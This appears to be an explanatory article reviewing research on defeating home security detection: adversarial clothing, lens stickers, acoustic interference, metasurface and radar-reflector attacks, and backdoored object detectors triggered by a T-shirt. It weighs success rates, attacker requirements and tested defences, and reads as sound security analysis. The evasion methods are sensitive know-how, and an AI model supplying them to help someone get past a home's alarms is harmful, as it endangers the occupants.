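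Their program chose each patch's position and rotation because it could not choose colours. It tested each arrangement on a three-dimensional model of a clothed person, covered with real thermal photographs taken by day and night, indoors and outdoors. Success in simulation declined once the coat had too many patches, and the group had earlier found that fully insulated clothing had only a weak effect. The detector may still classify a dark figure with a clear human outline as a person.

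Volunteers then turned on the spot 3, 5 or 7 metres from a thermal camera, and the researchers ran YOLOv9 on 6,000 pictures with a threshold of 0.7.

| Clothing | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| Patches in random places | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Optimised patches | 80.1% | 76.9% |

In a separate test with the wearer facing the camera, the success rate stayed above 78% from 3 to 8 metres and fell quickly at longer distances. Crossing the arms while standing reduced the rate from 81% to 61%, because the arms covered the patches on the chest. In weather above about 30°C, the patches warmed to nearly body temperature and the pattern faded.

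The coat was also much less effective against detectors it was not designed to fool. It hid its wearer from YOLOv8 50% of the time and from DINO, a transformer-based detector, only 19% of the time. A second coat, optimised against three detectors together, raised these figures to 68% and 57%.

### Clothing for two kinds of camera

A person who wants to hide from a colour camera and a thermal camera at once needs a pattern in both. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, combined the two in a T-shirt that stays plain black until the wearer switches on its heating pads. The heat makes a black coating turn transparent, which reveals a coloured pattern underneath. The warm pads form a second pattern for the thermal camera. The change takes about 50 seconds. (Their November 2025 paper already cites a journal version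 of the insulated-coat study, so that work is older than its online posting in August 2026 suggests.)

The program first searched for a pad shape that fooled a thermal detector, then kept that shape and optimised the colours inside it. In software, the attack worked much better on thermal images. It succeeded 80 to 89% of the time on one set of them, depending on the detector, but only 38 to 54% of the time on a set of ordinary photographs.

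Long and colleagues say that the finished shirt succeeded more than 80% of the time in real surveillance settings, but they give no table of the trials behind that figure. The figure is hard to reconcile with the much lower software results for colour pictures. Part of the difference could be because they chose the ten best designs for the physical tests, and the physical pattern may have covered more of the body. They base their distance and angle limits on example pictures rather than success rates. In these examples, the shirt worked in both colour and thermal pictures up to 30 metres away and within 35 degrees of straight ahead. Beyond 30 metres, it worked only in thermal pictures.

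The 30-metre limit can't be fairly compared with the 8 metres for the insulated coat, because Long and colleagues filmed with a camera from a professional drone. A lens that magnifies a distant person would also magnify the pattern.

*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence. Each small square of the shirt and trousers it tests carries either a printed colour or a film that looks cold to a thermal camera, never both, because a film over the print would dull its colours. Five volunteers wore this clothing or one of several alternatives while the researchers took 5,220 pairs of colour and thermal pictures from every side, at distances of 2 to 15 metres. The researchers used a threshold of 0.6.

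Three of their detectors combined the colour and thermal pictures before producing a result. These missed people in the adversarial clothing 74 to 79% of the time, compared with 15 to 20% for people in ordinary clothes. Separate copies of YOLOv11, each running on one kind of picture, missed the wearer in 61% of colour pictures and 64% of thermal ones.

Separate detectors are more interesting for a homeowner because a system could send an alert if either one found somebody. An intruder would then need both to miss him at once. If the misses were independent, that would happen in about 39% of picture pairs (0.612 × 0.644). If they weren't, the share could be anywhere from 26% to 61%. A thermal camera would therefore help even against clothing designed to fool it.

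It would help more against a burglar who had prepared only for the colour camera. At night, he would also have to avoid detection in the near-infrared picture. The clothing in these three studies targets colour, heat or both, so it might do little against a camera that lights the garden with its own infrared lamps.

### A sticker on the lens

Attackers can also interfere with the camera itself instead of changing what it films. In 2021, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues described a sticker for the lens in *The Translucent Patch*. It has a few soft-edged coloured spots, which tint parts of every picture. Each pixel under a spot becomes a mixture:

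new value = old value × (1 − opacity) + sticker colour × opacity

If a pixel has a brightness of 0.5 and the spot over it has a brightness of 0.9 and an opacity of 0.3, the resulting brightness is 0.62. The picture remains usable, but a program can choose the spots' positions, sizes and colours so that these small shifts lower the scores for one kind of object. The program also penalises changes in the scores of other objects, so the camera appears to work normally.

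The researchers put the sticker on a camera's lens and filmed driving scenes shown on a screen. YOLOv5 missed 42.27% of the stop signs but still detected nearly 80% of the other objects. People were among the objects the sticker was supposed to leave detectable, so the result is not evidence that a sticker can hide a burglar. An attacker could run the same calculation with people as the target, but people vary far more in shape and clothing than stop signs do.

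If such a sticker did work, it would have an advantage over a shirt because it stays in the same place in every frame, doesn't fold or turn away, and could hide several people at once. But someone would have to reach the lens, probably while the camera is filming, or tamper with the camera before the owner buys it. The tint would then be present in every recording, so the owner could notice it days before a break-in, although a faint blur is easy to mistake for dirt. Someone who can touch the lens could also just cover it, which is cruder but much more reliable.

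### Sound that shakes the camera

In principle, sound can distort a camera's image without anyone touching the camera. Each small part of a camera vibrates easily at certain frequencies. If a sound matches one of them, the lens or sensor moves slightly while the camera is taking a picture. This blurs the image and skews edges, which can cause a detector to misread it.

Earlier research used ultrasound to interfere with cameras that have image stabilisation. These cameras detect hand shake with a motion sensor and shift the lens or image sensor to cancel it. Ultrasound causes false motion readings, so the camera corrects for movement that never happened and blurs a steady picture. *Giving AI a Headache* (Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made detectors fail almost every time in a 2021 experiment by Ji and colleagues, but only at short range, because ultrasound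 fades quickly in air.

Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues played lower-pitched sound at a webcam without stabilisation. They suspect that the sound moved its light autofocus lens. They showed 100 photographs on a monitor, filmed each for three seconds with and without sound, and ran the object detector YOLO11 on the videos. With the most disruptive sounds, the detection rate fell by nearly 10% and the average confidence score by more than 7%. The detector missed some objects and mislabelled others. In one picture it mistook part of a road for a person, so the interference could also cause false alarms.

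The detection rate is the share of the detector's boxes that scored at least 0.5. This share would not count objects that lost their boxes entirely, so the interference may have harmed detection somewhat more than the rate indicates. The photographs contained all kinds of objects, and the paper gives no separate rate for people.

Even so, a drop of this size would rarely hide anyone. Suppose the detector normally finds an intruder in 90% of frames and the sound reduces that to about 80%. If it had three independent chances to detect him, it would miss all three in less than 1% of visits.

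Distance is a bigger problem for the attacker. The researchers fixed the webcam rigidly to the loudspeaker, so the vibration passed into it directly. They argue that low-pitched sound could work from farther away, but they did not test that, and a heavier camera screwed to a brick wall might hardly move. An attacker would also have to find the right sounds for the camera's model, presumably by testing another unit at home. An owner watching the live picture would see it shake or blur while the sound lasted, and anyone nearby might hear the sound.

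## Motion sensors: heat, radar and Wi-Fi

Motion sensors that use heat, radar or Wi-Fi take no pictures, so a patterned shirt or a sticker on a camera lens has no effect on them. They can raise an alarm by themselves, and in many battery-powered cameras a passive infrared (PIR) sensor also determines whether the camera records. Most of these sensors contain no learned model, so an attacker has to distort the measurement or exploit the rule that interprets it.

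### How heat becomes a pulse

A PIR sensor usually contains two small heat-sensitive elements, and its output is the difference between their signals. If sunlight slowly warms the whole room, both elements receive the same extra radiation and the difference stays near zero. The lens directs radiation from neighbouring zones of the room to different elements. Someone who walks across the zones warms first one element and then the other, so the output swings up and then down, which sets off the sensor.

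The strength of the pulse depends on how much warmer the person is than the background. Upadrashta, Choubisa and colleagues (2016), in *Animation and Chirplet-Based Development of a PIR Sensor Array for Intruder Classification*, give a formula for the radiation that reaches the sensor. Without the constants for the lens and the air, it is proportional to:

visible area × (T_person⁴ − T_background⁴) / distance²

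The temperatures are in kelvins, which are measured from absolute zero. If the outside of a person's clothes is at 30°C, the difference in brackets is almost five times as large in front of a 20°C wall as in front of a 28°C one. The pulse is therefore much weaker on a hot evening, even when nobody is tampering with the sensor.

Most home sensors amplify the pulse and use a simple circuit to compare it with a fixed threshold. The circuit is cheap and uses very little power. Makers can reduce false alarms from pets without a classifier by raising the threshold or aiming the zones above the floor.

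Anyone who gets past a plain PIR sensor has therefore exploited the physics of heat. Retraining can't fix this because the sensor has no machine-learning model. A sensor that measures something other than heat might still detect the person.

### Sensors that learn to tell people from animals

Upadrashta and colleagues stacked several PIR sensors in a tower to warn people at the edge of a forest in India about approaching wildlife. A single sensor can't distinguish a villager from a leopard or a swaying bush. In the tower, sensors at different heights separate tall intruders from short ones, and the timing of the pulses separates walkers from bushes. When somebody walks past in a straight line, the pulses come faster until the walker is closest to the tower and then slow down, whereas a branch moves back and forth.

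The researchers trained a classifier on 494 recordings of people, animals and vegetation. The animals included dogs at a training centre and tigers, leopards and wolves at a zoological park. The classifier first separated people and animals from vegetation, then people from animals, and was right 97.3% of the time overall. The sensor's processor couldn't handle the calculation, so the researchers ran it afterwards on a laptop. Small devices have become much faster since 2016, but this was an outdoor prototype, and a home sensor may not match its accuracy.

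How serious a mistake is depends on what the system does with each label. At the forest edge, both a person and a leopard are worth a warning. A home system that ignores animals will stay silent if it labels a burglar as a dog, and the opposite mistake will cause a false alarm. In the forest data, the first step recognised 98.6% of intruders and the second recognised 98.5% of people. Multiplying these rates gives about 97%, so roughly 3 people in 100 would be labelled as vegetation or an animal.

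A plain sensor with a fixed threshold would have reacted to those three people if their pulses were strong enough. The learned classifier removes many false alarms but can miss people a plain sensor would detect. Nobody in the study was trying to fool it. The intruders moved in straight lines, and the design assumes a single intruder moving at a steady speed.

### What Wi-Fi devices measure

Wi-Fi sensing uses signals that devices in the house already exchange. A signal travels from one device to another along many paths, some direct and others reflected by walls, furniture and people. For every packet, the receiver estimates how these paths together have changed the signal's strength and phase (the position of the wave in its cycle), because it needs this estimate to decode the data. Engineers call the combined effect the channel. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *RIStealth*, divide the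 channel into a part that stays the same and a part that movement causes:

H = H_static + H_event

Suppose the unchanging paths have a combined strength of 1 and the reflection from a person has a strength of 0.1. The total is 1.1 when the two waves are in step and 0.9 when they are opposed. At about 5.5 gigahertz, the wavelength is roughly 5.4 centimetres. If two Wi-Fi devices stand side by side and a person walks straight away from them, every 2.7 centimetres of movement lengthens the reflected path by one wavelength. Someone walking at a metre a second therefore makes the total rise and fall about 37 times a second, whereas in an empty room it hardly changes.

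A simple detector measures this variation and raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. The detector works equally well in the dark. Home security products that use Wi-Fi sensing are already on sale, and the Wi-Fi standard has included sensing since 2025, according to Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*.

A metasurface is a flat panel whose many small elements can be switched to change how it reflects radio waves. It adds a third part to the channel:

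H = H_static + H_event + H_meta(c)

Here, c stands for the settings of all the elements. Switching an element changes the phase of its small reflection, so the attacker can make the total larger, smaller or more variable. The panel can only add to the other two parts of the channel, not remove them. Unlike a jammer, it sends no signal of its own. Zhou and colleagues argue that its reflections therefore look much like those from ordinary objects, and that a check for unusual transmission power would not find it.

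### Raising the threshold to hide a person

Radio conditions change when a neighbour's network becomes busy or somebody moves a cupboard. Many Wi-Fi detectors therefore adjust their threshold, multiplying a base value by the variation measured in the last quiet period. This reduces false alarms, but it also lets an attacker change the threshold by changing what the detector measures during a period that seems quiet.

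Suppose the threshold is three times the recent noise. With noise at 1, the threshold is 3, and a walking person who adds 5 triggers the alarm. If the noise rises slowly to 2.8 without exceeding the threshold, the system raises the threshold to 8.4. The walker and the noise together now reach at most 7.8, so the walker doesn't trigger the alarm.

RIStealth combines this strategy with another. While the intruder is some distance from the Wi-Fi devices, the panel directs reflections away from the receiver, so his movement disturbs the channel less. As he gets closer, the panel gradually adds variation until the threshold is high enough to hide him.

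Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on their own reproduction of a published detection method, AR-Alarm, using one transmitter and one receiver in a classroom. Four volunteers each made about 30 attempts. The attack cut the share of intrusions detected from 95.1% to 16.4%, a very poor result for an alarm, though a burglar would still run a serious risk of being detected.

The protection also didn't cover the whole room. The researchers divided the floor into squares and counted a square as blind if an intruder could reach it and the system detected a person walking there less than 20% of the time. Blind squares made up less than a tenth of the area without the attack and at least half with it. Most of the intruders the system still detected were outside these squares.

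In another test, with the panel behind a wall, the system detected movement for a smaller share of the time, but the number of intrusions it detected fell much less. The wall weakened the panel's effect, so the threshold did not rise enough to hide the largest movements. This matters for a house because a burglar starts outside its walls.

Zhou and colleagues attacked a detector that uses an adaptive threshold rather than a learned model. They chose this method because they considered it more practical, and they write that commercial products use it too. They did not attack a commercial product or a system with several pairs of devices, and they left learned detectors to future work. The experiment is strong evidence that an attacker can manipulate an adaptive threshold, but much weaker evidence about any particular alarm on sale.

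### The same weakness in radar

A security radar has a similar threshold. It sends out short radio sweeps that rise steadily in frequency. The farther away an object is, the more the outgoing frequency has risen by the time its echo returns, so the difference between the two frequencies gives the object's distance. Small changes in the echo from one sweep to the next give the object's speed towards or away from the radar.

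The width of the sweep limits how finely the radar can separate distances:

smallest separable distance = speed of light / (2 × width of the sweep)

A radar with a sweep 500 megahertz wide can tell two objects apart if their distances from it differ by at least 0.3 metres. The radar arranges its measurements in a grid, with distance along one side and speed along the other. Each cell contains the strength of the echo at that distance and speed, and a person may fill only a few cells. To decide whether a strong echo comes from a real object, the software compares its strength with a multiple of the average strength of the surrounding cells.

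In a simplified grid, a person's cell has a strength of 40 and each of the eight cells used for comparison has a strength of 1. The threshold is five times the average of the comparison cells, or 5, so the radar detects the person. If two of the eight cells instead contain strong echoes of 40 each, the average rises to 10.75 and the threshold to about 54. The radar then misses the person, even though their echo is as strong as before.

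In *Practical Reflection Manipulation on mmWave-Based Physical Intrusion Detection* (2025), Akinwale, Gao and colleagues used this effect to hide an intruder with moving reflectors that cost less than 100 dollars. The reflectors also had to hide one another, because detecting a reflector would still have triggered the alarm. The researchers counted a frame as concealed only if the radar detected no moving object anywhere.

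| Intruder | Frames concealed |
| --- | --- |
| Robot, outdoors | 44.2% |
| Robot, in a corridor | 34% |
| Person, outdoors | 14.8% |
| Person with radar-absorbing foam on the chest, outdoors | 39.3% |

Without the reflectors, the radar detected the robot in every frame. A person was harder to hide because a human body is larger and its parts move at different speeds. The researchers suspect that the attack was weaker in the corridor because echoes from the walls disturbed the pattern it depended on.

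As with printed patterns, these per-frame results look much less impressive over a whole visit. The person covered two metres at 0.3 metres a second, far below normal walking speed, while the radar recorded 40 frames a second, or about 270 frames in total. Even with the foam, the radar detected something in roughly 160 of them, which would be plenty for a system that needs only a few detections.

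The attacker also needs to know the radar's position, its resolution and the settings of its threshold rule. For some combinations of distance and speed resolution, Akinwale and colleagues found no arrangement of reflectors that worked. The apparatus was more than a metre across, so it would be awkward in a doorway and obvious on any camera.

A small software change nearly eliminated the effect by replacing the average with the median, the middle value when the comparison cells are sorted by strength. In the simplified grid, six of the eight cells still have a strength of 1, so the median stays at 1, the threshold stays at 5 and the radar detects the person. Akinwale and colleagues warn that a more elaborate set of reflectors could affect enough cells to move the median too, but they did not test such an adaptive attack.

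They also point out that an intruder is still easy to recognise in the full grid of echoes, even among the reflectors. A learned detector that uses the whole grid might therefore succeed where the threshold fails, but it would need more computing power and training data and could have weaknesses of its own.

### Disturbing a learned Wi-Fi model

Some Wi-Fi systems do use learned models, mostly to recognise what a person is doing. In the 2021 paper *IS-WARS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues proposed misleading these models with signals from ZigBee, a low-power radio standard common in smart-home devices. ZigBee can share frequencies with Wi-Fi, so its signals distort the Wi-Fi receiver's estimate of the channel. The attacker has to keep the interference moderate because this attack, unlike jamming, needs Wi-Fi communication to continue. In the researchers' measurements, stronger ZigBee signals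 distorted the estimate more up to a certain level, but beyond it the effect shrank because the Wi-Fi transmitter paused or the receiver discarded damaged packets.

In *Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to make one disturbance work against many models. They optimised a signal on three models they knew fully, then transmitted it in a meeting room and an office to disrupt other models. This resembles transferring a printed pattern to an unknown camera, but it is harder because the disturbance arrives out of step with the legitimate signal and changes as it crosses the room.

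| Task | Fall in accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Recognising gestures | 79.6% |
| Locating a person indoors | 78.4% |
| Identifying a person | 68.3% |
| Recognising the state of someone's breathing | 65.2% |

The figures are probably percentage points. The gesture model chose among fifteen gestures, and its accuracy fell to 9.2%, close to the 6.7% expected from guessing. Location was a useful test of transfer because the researchers used no location model or data when they optimised the signal.

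None of the four tasks is intrusion detection, and the results don't easily carry over to it. A model that mistakes one gesture for another still detects that somebody is there. An added disturbance may also look like movement and set off a simple motion alarm. To hide a burglar, the attacker would need to make the model classify the room as empty, which Cao and colleagues did not test.

As a defence, they retrained the models to recognise disturbed signals as a separate class, and the models then identified more than 97% of those signals in both rooms. However, the training examples came from the same attack, and the researchers did not test a new signal optimised against the retrained models.

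### Imitating a person who is not there

In a November 2026 paper, Kortz and colleagues use a metasurface panel for nearly the opposite purpose, to make a Wi-Fi sensor report an event that never happened, such as a person walking through an empty room. They call the result a physical deepfake. The attack does not hide a real person, and it assumes that nobody else is moving in the room.

They describe sensing as a chain:

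event → signal → measurement → features → inferred event

A person walking through a room changes the radio signal, which the receiver turns into a measurement of the channel. Software extracts features from the measurement, such as the speed of the movement, and a classifier uses them to choose a label. An attack can produce the wrong label without imitating another event closely, or it can reproduce that event's features or its entire measurement. A physical deepfake aims to reproduce the measurement, so everything the software calculates from it would match too.

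The attacker needs a recording of the event he wants to imitate. He trains a neural network to predict how the panel's settings affect the channel, then uses it to find a sequence of settings that recreates the recording. The aim is for H_meta to replace the H_event that a real person would have caused.

To train this network, the attacker has to know how the panel affects a receiver he can't access. The paper considers five ways to find out, in order of decreasing knowledge of the channel.

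| Setting | Source of the attacker's knowledge | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dishonest partner | He controls the device that sends signals to the sensor | In the laboratory, copies of walking, clapping and sitting down were nearly as accurate as repeated measurements |
| Eavesdropper | He reads the unencrypted channel reports that Wi-Fi devices send each other | Three breathing monitors gave rates of 9.8 to 10.2 breaths a minute, when the recorded person had breathed at 10 |
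| Physical replica | He rebuilds the system in another room | The classifier chose the intended activity 34% of the time |
| Eavesdropping antenna | He places his own antenna in the victim's room | The classifier chose the intended activity 58% of the time |
| Environment cloning | He records once how an object reflects radio waves, then replaces it with the panel | The panel's reflection was closer to the object's than that of any other test object |

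The 34% and 58% come from a classifier that chose between clapping, jumping, sitting down, walking and waving, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The classifier was trained only on genuine recordings and classified about 92% of such recordings correctly. When the researchers scrambled the order of the samples in a deepfake, the success rate fell to about 20%, so the classifier was responding to the pattern of movement and not just the strength of the signal.

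The attack with the eavesdropping antenna clearly succeeded, though it worked far less reliably than a genuine movement. The replica result is less convincing because it varied by 13 percentage points between rounds of the test (one standard deviation), almost as much as its 14-point lead over guessing. Part of the problem was the attacker's recordings. The classifier recognised only 46.7% of the genuine movements recorded in the replica, so even a perfect copy of them would have failed about half the time.

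The 58% figure measures how often the classifier labelled a deepfake as the intended activity, not the chance of triggering an intruder alarm. The classifier had no label for an empty room, so it had to assign one of the five activities to whatever it received. A deepfake of waving that it labelled as walking counted as a failure, although a burglar alarm might react to either. Measuring the chance of a false alarm would require testing the attack on a detector that could also report that nobody was there.

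A burglar could still benefit from false alarms, since an owner who is tired of them may ignore a real one. Using this method to hide himself would be much harder, because the panel would have to produce the exact opposite of H_event at every moment, and moving a few centimetres can reverse the phase of his reflection. Kortz and colleagues did not try to hide a person this way.

### Why a perfect classifier would also be fooled

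An adversarial shirt exploits a mistake in the detector. The person is still in the picture, and a perfect detector would draw a box around him. Most defences against such patterns are meant to make real detectors more accurate, for example with better training data.

A perfect physical deepfake produces the same measurement as a real person walking through the room, so no classifier, however well trained, can tell the two apart from that measurement alone. The system would need other information, such as a camera image or a reading from a sensor that the panel does not affect.

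RISiren, an older metasurface attack from 2024, switched a panel between two settings to imitate the speed pattern of a movement. Kortz and colleagues found that it reproduced the intended speed pattern but left abrupt jumps in the raw channel. Natural movement does not cause these jumps, so a defender who checked the raw measurement could detect the attack. In the same comparison, the physical deepfake followed the recording in both the speed pattern and the raw channel.

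The practical versions are imperfect imitations, however. In the tests with the replica and the antenna, errors in the copies appeared as noise and often caused the classifier to label the copies as clapping or walking. A better classifier might reject some of these copies, or it might recognise the intended movement more often, which would make it easier to fool.

### What the attacker needs, and which defences researchers tested

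| Study | Effect | Main requirements | Countermeasure tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues | Hides a moving person from a Wi-Fi detector | A panel near the Wi-Fi devices, and an estimate of where they are | None |
| Akinwale and colleagues | Hides a person from radar in some frames | Reflectors on the intruder, and the radar's position and settings | A median threshold, which nearly eliminated the effect |
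| Cao and colleagues | Makes learned Wi-Fi models give wrong answers | A transmitter within range, and models to practise on | Retraining, which identified over 97% of disturbances |
| Kortz and colleagues | Imitates movement in a still room | A panel near the devices, a recording of the event and knowledge of the channel | None |

For a burglar, placing the panel is probably the hardest part. A stranger can leave one in a café or an office lobby, but in a private house he would have to get past the alarm before he could interfere with it. A guest or a tradesman could place one more easily. The volunteers in Zhou and colleagues' main test carried the panel in with them, which avoids an earlier visit. But raising the threshold took about 20 seconds, and the intruder was already in the room by then.

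Moving furniture or devices can also make the prepared settings useless, Kortz and colleagues note. An attacker who can keep listening to the channel can update them, but one who relies on a replica can't. Everyday changes in a home therefore give some protection against an imitation prepared in advance, though nobody has measured how much.

Wi-Fi makers could deny attackers one source of information by encrypting the channel reports that devices exchange. Kortz and colleagues propose this, along with switching to frequencies beyond the panel's range and checking whether several radio links agree. They didn't test these as defences, but they found that the copies became less accurate as the panel had to match more antenna links and a wider band of frequencies at once. With 16 links and the full band, an imitation of clapping missed their strictest standard, which is met only when the sensor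 can't tell a copy from a repeated measurement of the real event. The imitation still reproduced the rough shape of the movement, and the researchers expect many such copies to fool a classifier.

Zhou and colleagues suggest defending against the threshold attack on Wi-Fi by watching for a suspicious rise in the threshold. They acknowledge that ordinary noise also raises the threshold, so this defense could bring back the false alarms that the adaptive threshold was supposed to prevent. An attacker could also vary the disturbance to make the rise look more natural.

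## Corrupted training data and hidden triggers

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the examples from which a model learns, so the model is already wrong when its maker installs it in a camera. A printed pattern or a metasurface instead deceives a system that had been working properly. Crude poisoning, such as random wrong labels, would make a detector worse at finding people in general, and the maker would probably notice this in testing. A backdoor is a hidden rule that has no effect until a chosen trigger comes into view, so it is harder to notice.

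A backdoor trigger can look much more ordinary than an adversarial patch because the attacker chooses the object first and training then adapts the detector's weights to it. A patch has to exploit the weights of a finished detector. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) used as their trigger a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, which they bought online for about $3.50.

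A backdoor can remove the box around a real object, give the object a wrong label or add a box where there is nothing (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, *ODPure*, 2026). In a home, removing the box causes a missed detection, as does a wrong label such as "dog" if the owner has turned off pet alerts. Added boxes cause false alarms. *AnywhereDoor* (2025) combines all these effects in one backdoor that lowers accuracy on clean pictures by only 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points.

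### How the rule gets into the model

During training, a program shows the detector pictures in which annotators have drawn boxes around the objects, then adjusts the detector's weights to bring its output closer to those boxes. Any region without a box counts as background, so the program penalises a high "person" score there.

Suppose a small share of the training pictures show someone in the trigger shirt with no box around them. The detector fits the full set of pictures best by learning an exception and treating a person in that shirt as background. Lowering its scores for people in general would cause large errors on the ordinary pictures, which are far more numerous.

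This is hard to find because the maker's test pictures almost certainly don't include the shirt, and without it the detector does as well as a clean one would. In the simple detector described earlier, which turns a raw score into a confidence, a person with a raw score of 3 has a confidence of about 0.95. If training gives the shirt a weight of −6, wearing it lowers that person's raw score to −3 and the confidence to about 0.05. Without the shirt, the weight adds nothing and the confidence stays at about 0.95.

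### Ordinary clothes as triggers

Poisoning a small share of the training pictures can be enough to plant a working backdoor. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) used a clothing pattern as the trigger and reports a success rate of 57.5% when 1% of the training pictures were poisoned, 85.0% at 5% and only 90.0% at 50%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell only slightly, from 56.5% without poisoning to between 54.9% and 55.8% with it. The success rates probably come from digitally altered pictures, since the paper describes its filmed T-shirt tests separately.

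Ma and colleagues' poisoned pictures made up about 3% of the training set and had boxes around everyone except the person in the blue shirt. People in black and yellow versions of the shirt kept their boxes, so the detector learned to react only to the blue one. The researchers then used a phone to film other people in the shirt at distances of up to 10 metres, in places such as a corridor, a car park entrance and a basketball court. The table gives averages over the 16 main videos that showed the front of the shirt. Accuracy is the mean average precision on a standard set of test pictures.

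| Detector | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, backdoored model | Frames in which it missed the wearer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv3 | 86.2% | 86.1% | 97.9% |
| YOLOv4 | 85.2% | 86.3% | 98.6% |
| CenterNet | 76.5% | 76.5% | 99.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, poisoned data only | 79.8% | – | 14.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, attacker controls the training | 79.8% | 79.8% | 94.0% |

Faster R-CNN resisted the poisoned data because it trains on only a random sample of the background regions, so it often leaves out the person without a box. The average was 14.3%, but results ranged from 0% in one video to 89% in another. When Ma and colleagues also changed the training procedure, this protection disappeared.

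These backdoors hid people for much longer than the printed patterns did. YOLOv3 missed the wearer in every frame of 11 of the 16 videos, YOLOv4 in 9 and CenterNet in 12. These videos lasted 6 to 14 seconds. Faster R-CNN missed the wearer throughout just four videos, and only when the attacker controlled the training. The longest gap in detection that Huang and colleagues achieved in their simulated street was about 1.2 seconds. A backdoor could therefore hide someone for the entire walk from the gate to the door, which no printed pattern in the earlier tests reliably did. As in some of those tests, a badly fitting box counted as a miss, so the true figures may be somewhat lower.

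The bear is on the front of the shirt, so when the wearer walked away from the camera, the detector missed them in only 5 of 661 frames. The trigger also needs the blue colour, so it would probably fail in the grey picture of a camera in night mode. But an attacker could choose a trigger that doesn't depend on colour. *Physical Backdoor*, a 2024 study of thermal cameras, used objects at particular temperatures as triggers and reports success rates of up to 98.21% in digital tests.

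A backdoor can also cause a detector to miss innocent people. Ma and colleagues tested three other blue shirts with different pictures, and the detector missed the wearer in 0%, 0.4% and 14.5% of frames. A manufacturer that investigated these misses might discover the backdoor, but a customer would probably take them for ordinary errors.

### Poisoned pictures with correct labels

A person without a box is easy to spot if someone checks the training pictures by hand. *TransCAB* (2022) hides the unboxed person by exploiting a routine step in training, when software shrinks large photographs to the size the detector accepts. The checker sees the full-size picture, which shows, say, a bicycle and a pedestrian with correct boxes. In the shrunken version, which the detector learns from, somebody in the trigger shirt also appears, without a box.

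With 20 such pictures in a training set of 14,041 (0.14%), YOLOv4 missed the wearer 90 to 94% of the time across three carefully chosen sets of 20. When the 20 were chosen at random, the miss rate could be as low as 59%. The same pictures often worked on a related detector. One set succeeded 92% of the time on YOLOv4 and 86% on YOLOv3, but another fell from 95% on YOLOv4 to 36% on CenterNet.

This method depends on the attacker guessing the size to which the software will shrink the pictures. Ma and colleagues add that resizing each picture twice defeats the method, so it is less of a threat to a maker who knows about it.

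### Why some success rates are too high

*BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) re-examined earlier backdoors and found that the usual measures exaggerate their effect. One attack, BadDet, was meant to make detectors mislabel objects, and it produced the wrong label more than 99% of the time on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. But detectors can draw several boxes around one object, and in 45 to 76% of cases, depending on the detector, the correct label also appeared. A home camera that labelled an intruder both "dog" and "person" would still send a person alert.

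Backdoors that remove objects also did worse than expected. The two earlier methods that Dunnett and colleagues tested hid only 29–44% of objects from the detectors Faster R-CNN and FCOS, although one of the methods hid 98% from the transformer-based DINO. Their own method hid 97–98% from all three, but the attacker must control the training as well as the data, because the method adds a penalty whenever the model gives a confident, correct label to an object that carries the trigger. In tests with photographs of real traffic signs, its success rate fell from 93–98% with digitally added triggers to 60–85% with physical ones.

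Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone is an unreliable way to plant a backdoor, which seems to contradict the results for the blue shirt. The most likely explanation is that their trigger was a small square, at most about a tenth as wide as the object, and had to hide any kind of object, whereas a shirt covers much of its wearer and has to hide only people. The shirt is more relevant to burglary, but their results suggest that small logos or badges would work less well.

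### How bad data could reach a home camera

Outsiders supply and label training pictures. *TransCAB* lists paid annotators, volunteers, pictures collected from the web and dishonest employees as possible sources of poisoned ones. It gives the example of FLIC, a set of pictures of people that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace annotated and curators then checked. It is conjecture that anyone has poisoned a dataset used to train a home camera's software. A maker may train on far more pictures than the researchers did. At the researchers' rate of 0.14%, an attacker would need to poison 1,400 pictures in a set of a million, though the experiments don't establish whether the share or the number of poisoned pictures matters more.

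A small maker can save time by buying a finished detector and training it further. Ma and colleagues tried this by retraining their backdoored CenterNet on clean pictures to recognise elephants and stop signs as well. The shirt still hid its wearer in 78.5% of frames on average, ranging from 53% to 100% across the videos. A dishonest supplier would also control the original training, which makes Faster R-CNN vulnerable too.

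The same risk applies to newer detectors that look for whatever the user names in words. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) planted backdoors in one such detector by training only a small set of added inputs, and the trigger made it miss objects in nearly every test. But on drone photographs, accuracy for the targeted objects fell from 24.8% to 4.5% even without the trigger, which a buyer would notice. These laboratory results do not show that any camera maker has bought a backdoored model.

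*Customer footage and feedback.* This route is better documented, at least for data collection. Jacobs describes a campaign that Eufy, a camera brand of the Chinese company Anker, ran from December 2024 to February 2025 (*Anker paid Eufy owners $2 per video to train its AI*). Eufy wanted 20,000 videos of package thefts and 20,000 of people trying to open car doors, and it accepted staged ones, according to PetaPixel's *Anker Paid Eufy Camera Users $2 Per Video to Train AI* (2025). Eufy said on its own forum that it needed acted scenes because customers had not submitted enough videos of real crimes.

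Android Authority's *Not enough package thieves to train your AI?* (2025) reports a limit of $40 per camera, or 20 clips. A customer with three cameras could therefore have supplied 60 paid clips, 0.15% of the 40,000 that Eufy wanted. That is close to the share that worked in *TransCAB*, but an attack on Eufy would be harder than this comparison suggests. Eufy paid only for approved clips, so it presumably checked them. Customers also supplied the video but probably not the boxes, and if Eufy's annotators correctly boxed a person in a trigger shirt, training the detector on that clip would do no harm. The campaign shows that strangers' staged footage can enter a company's training data, but there is no evidence that anyone used it to plant a backdoor.

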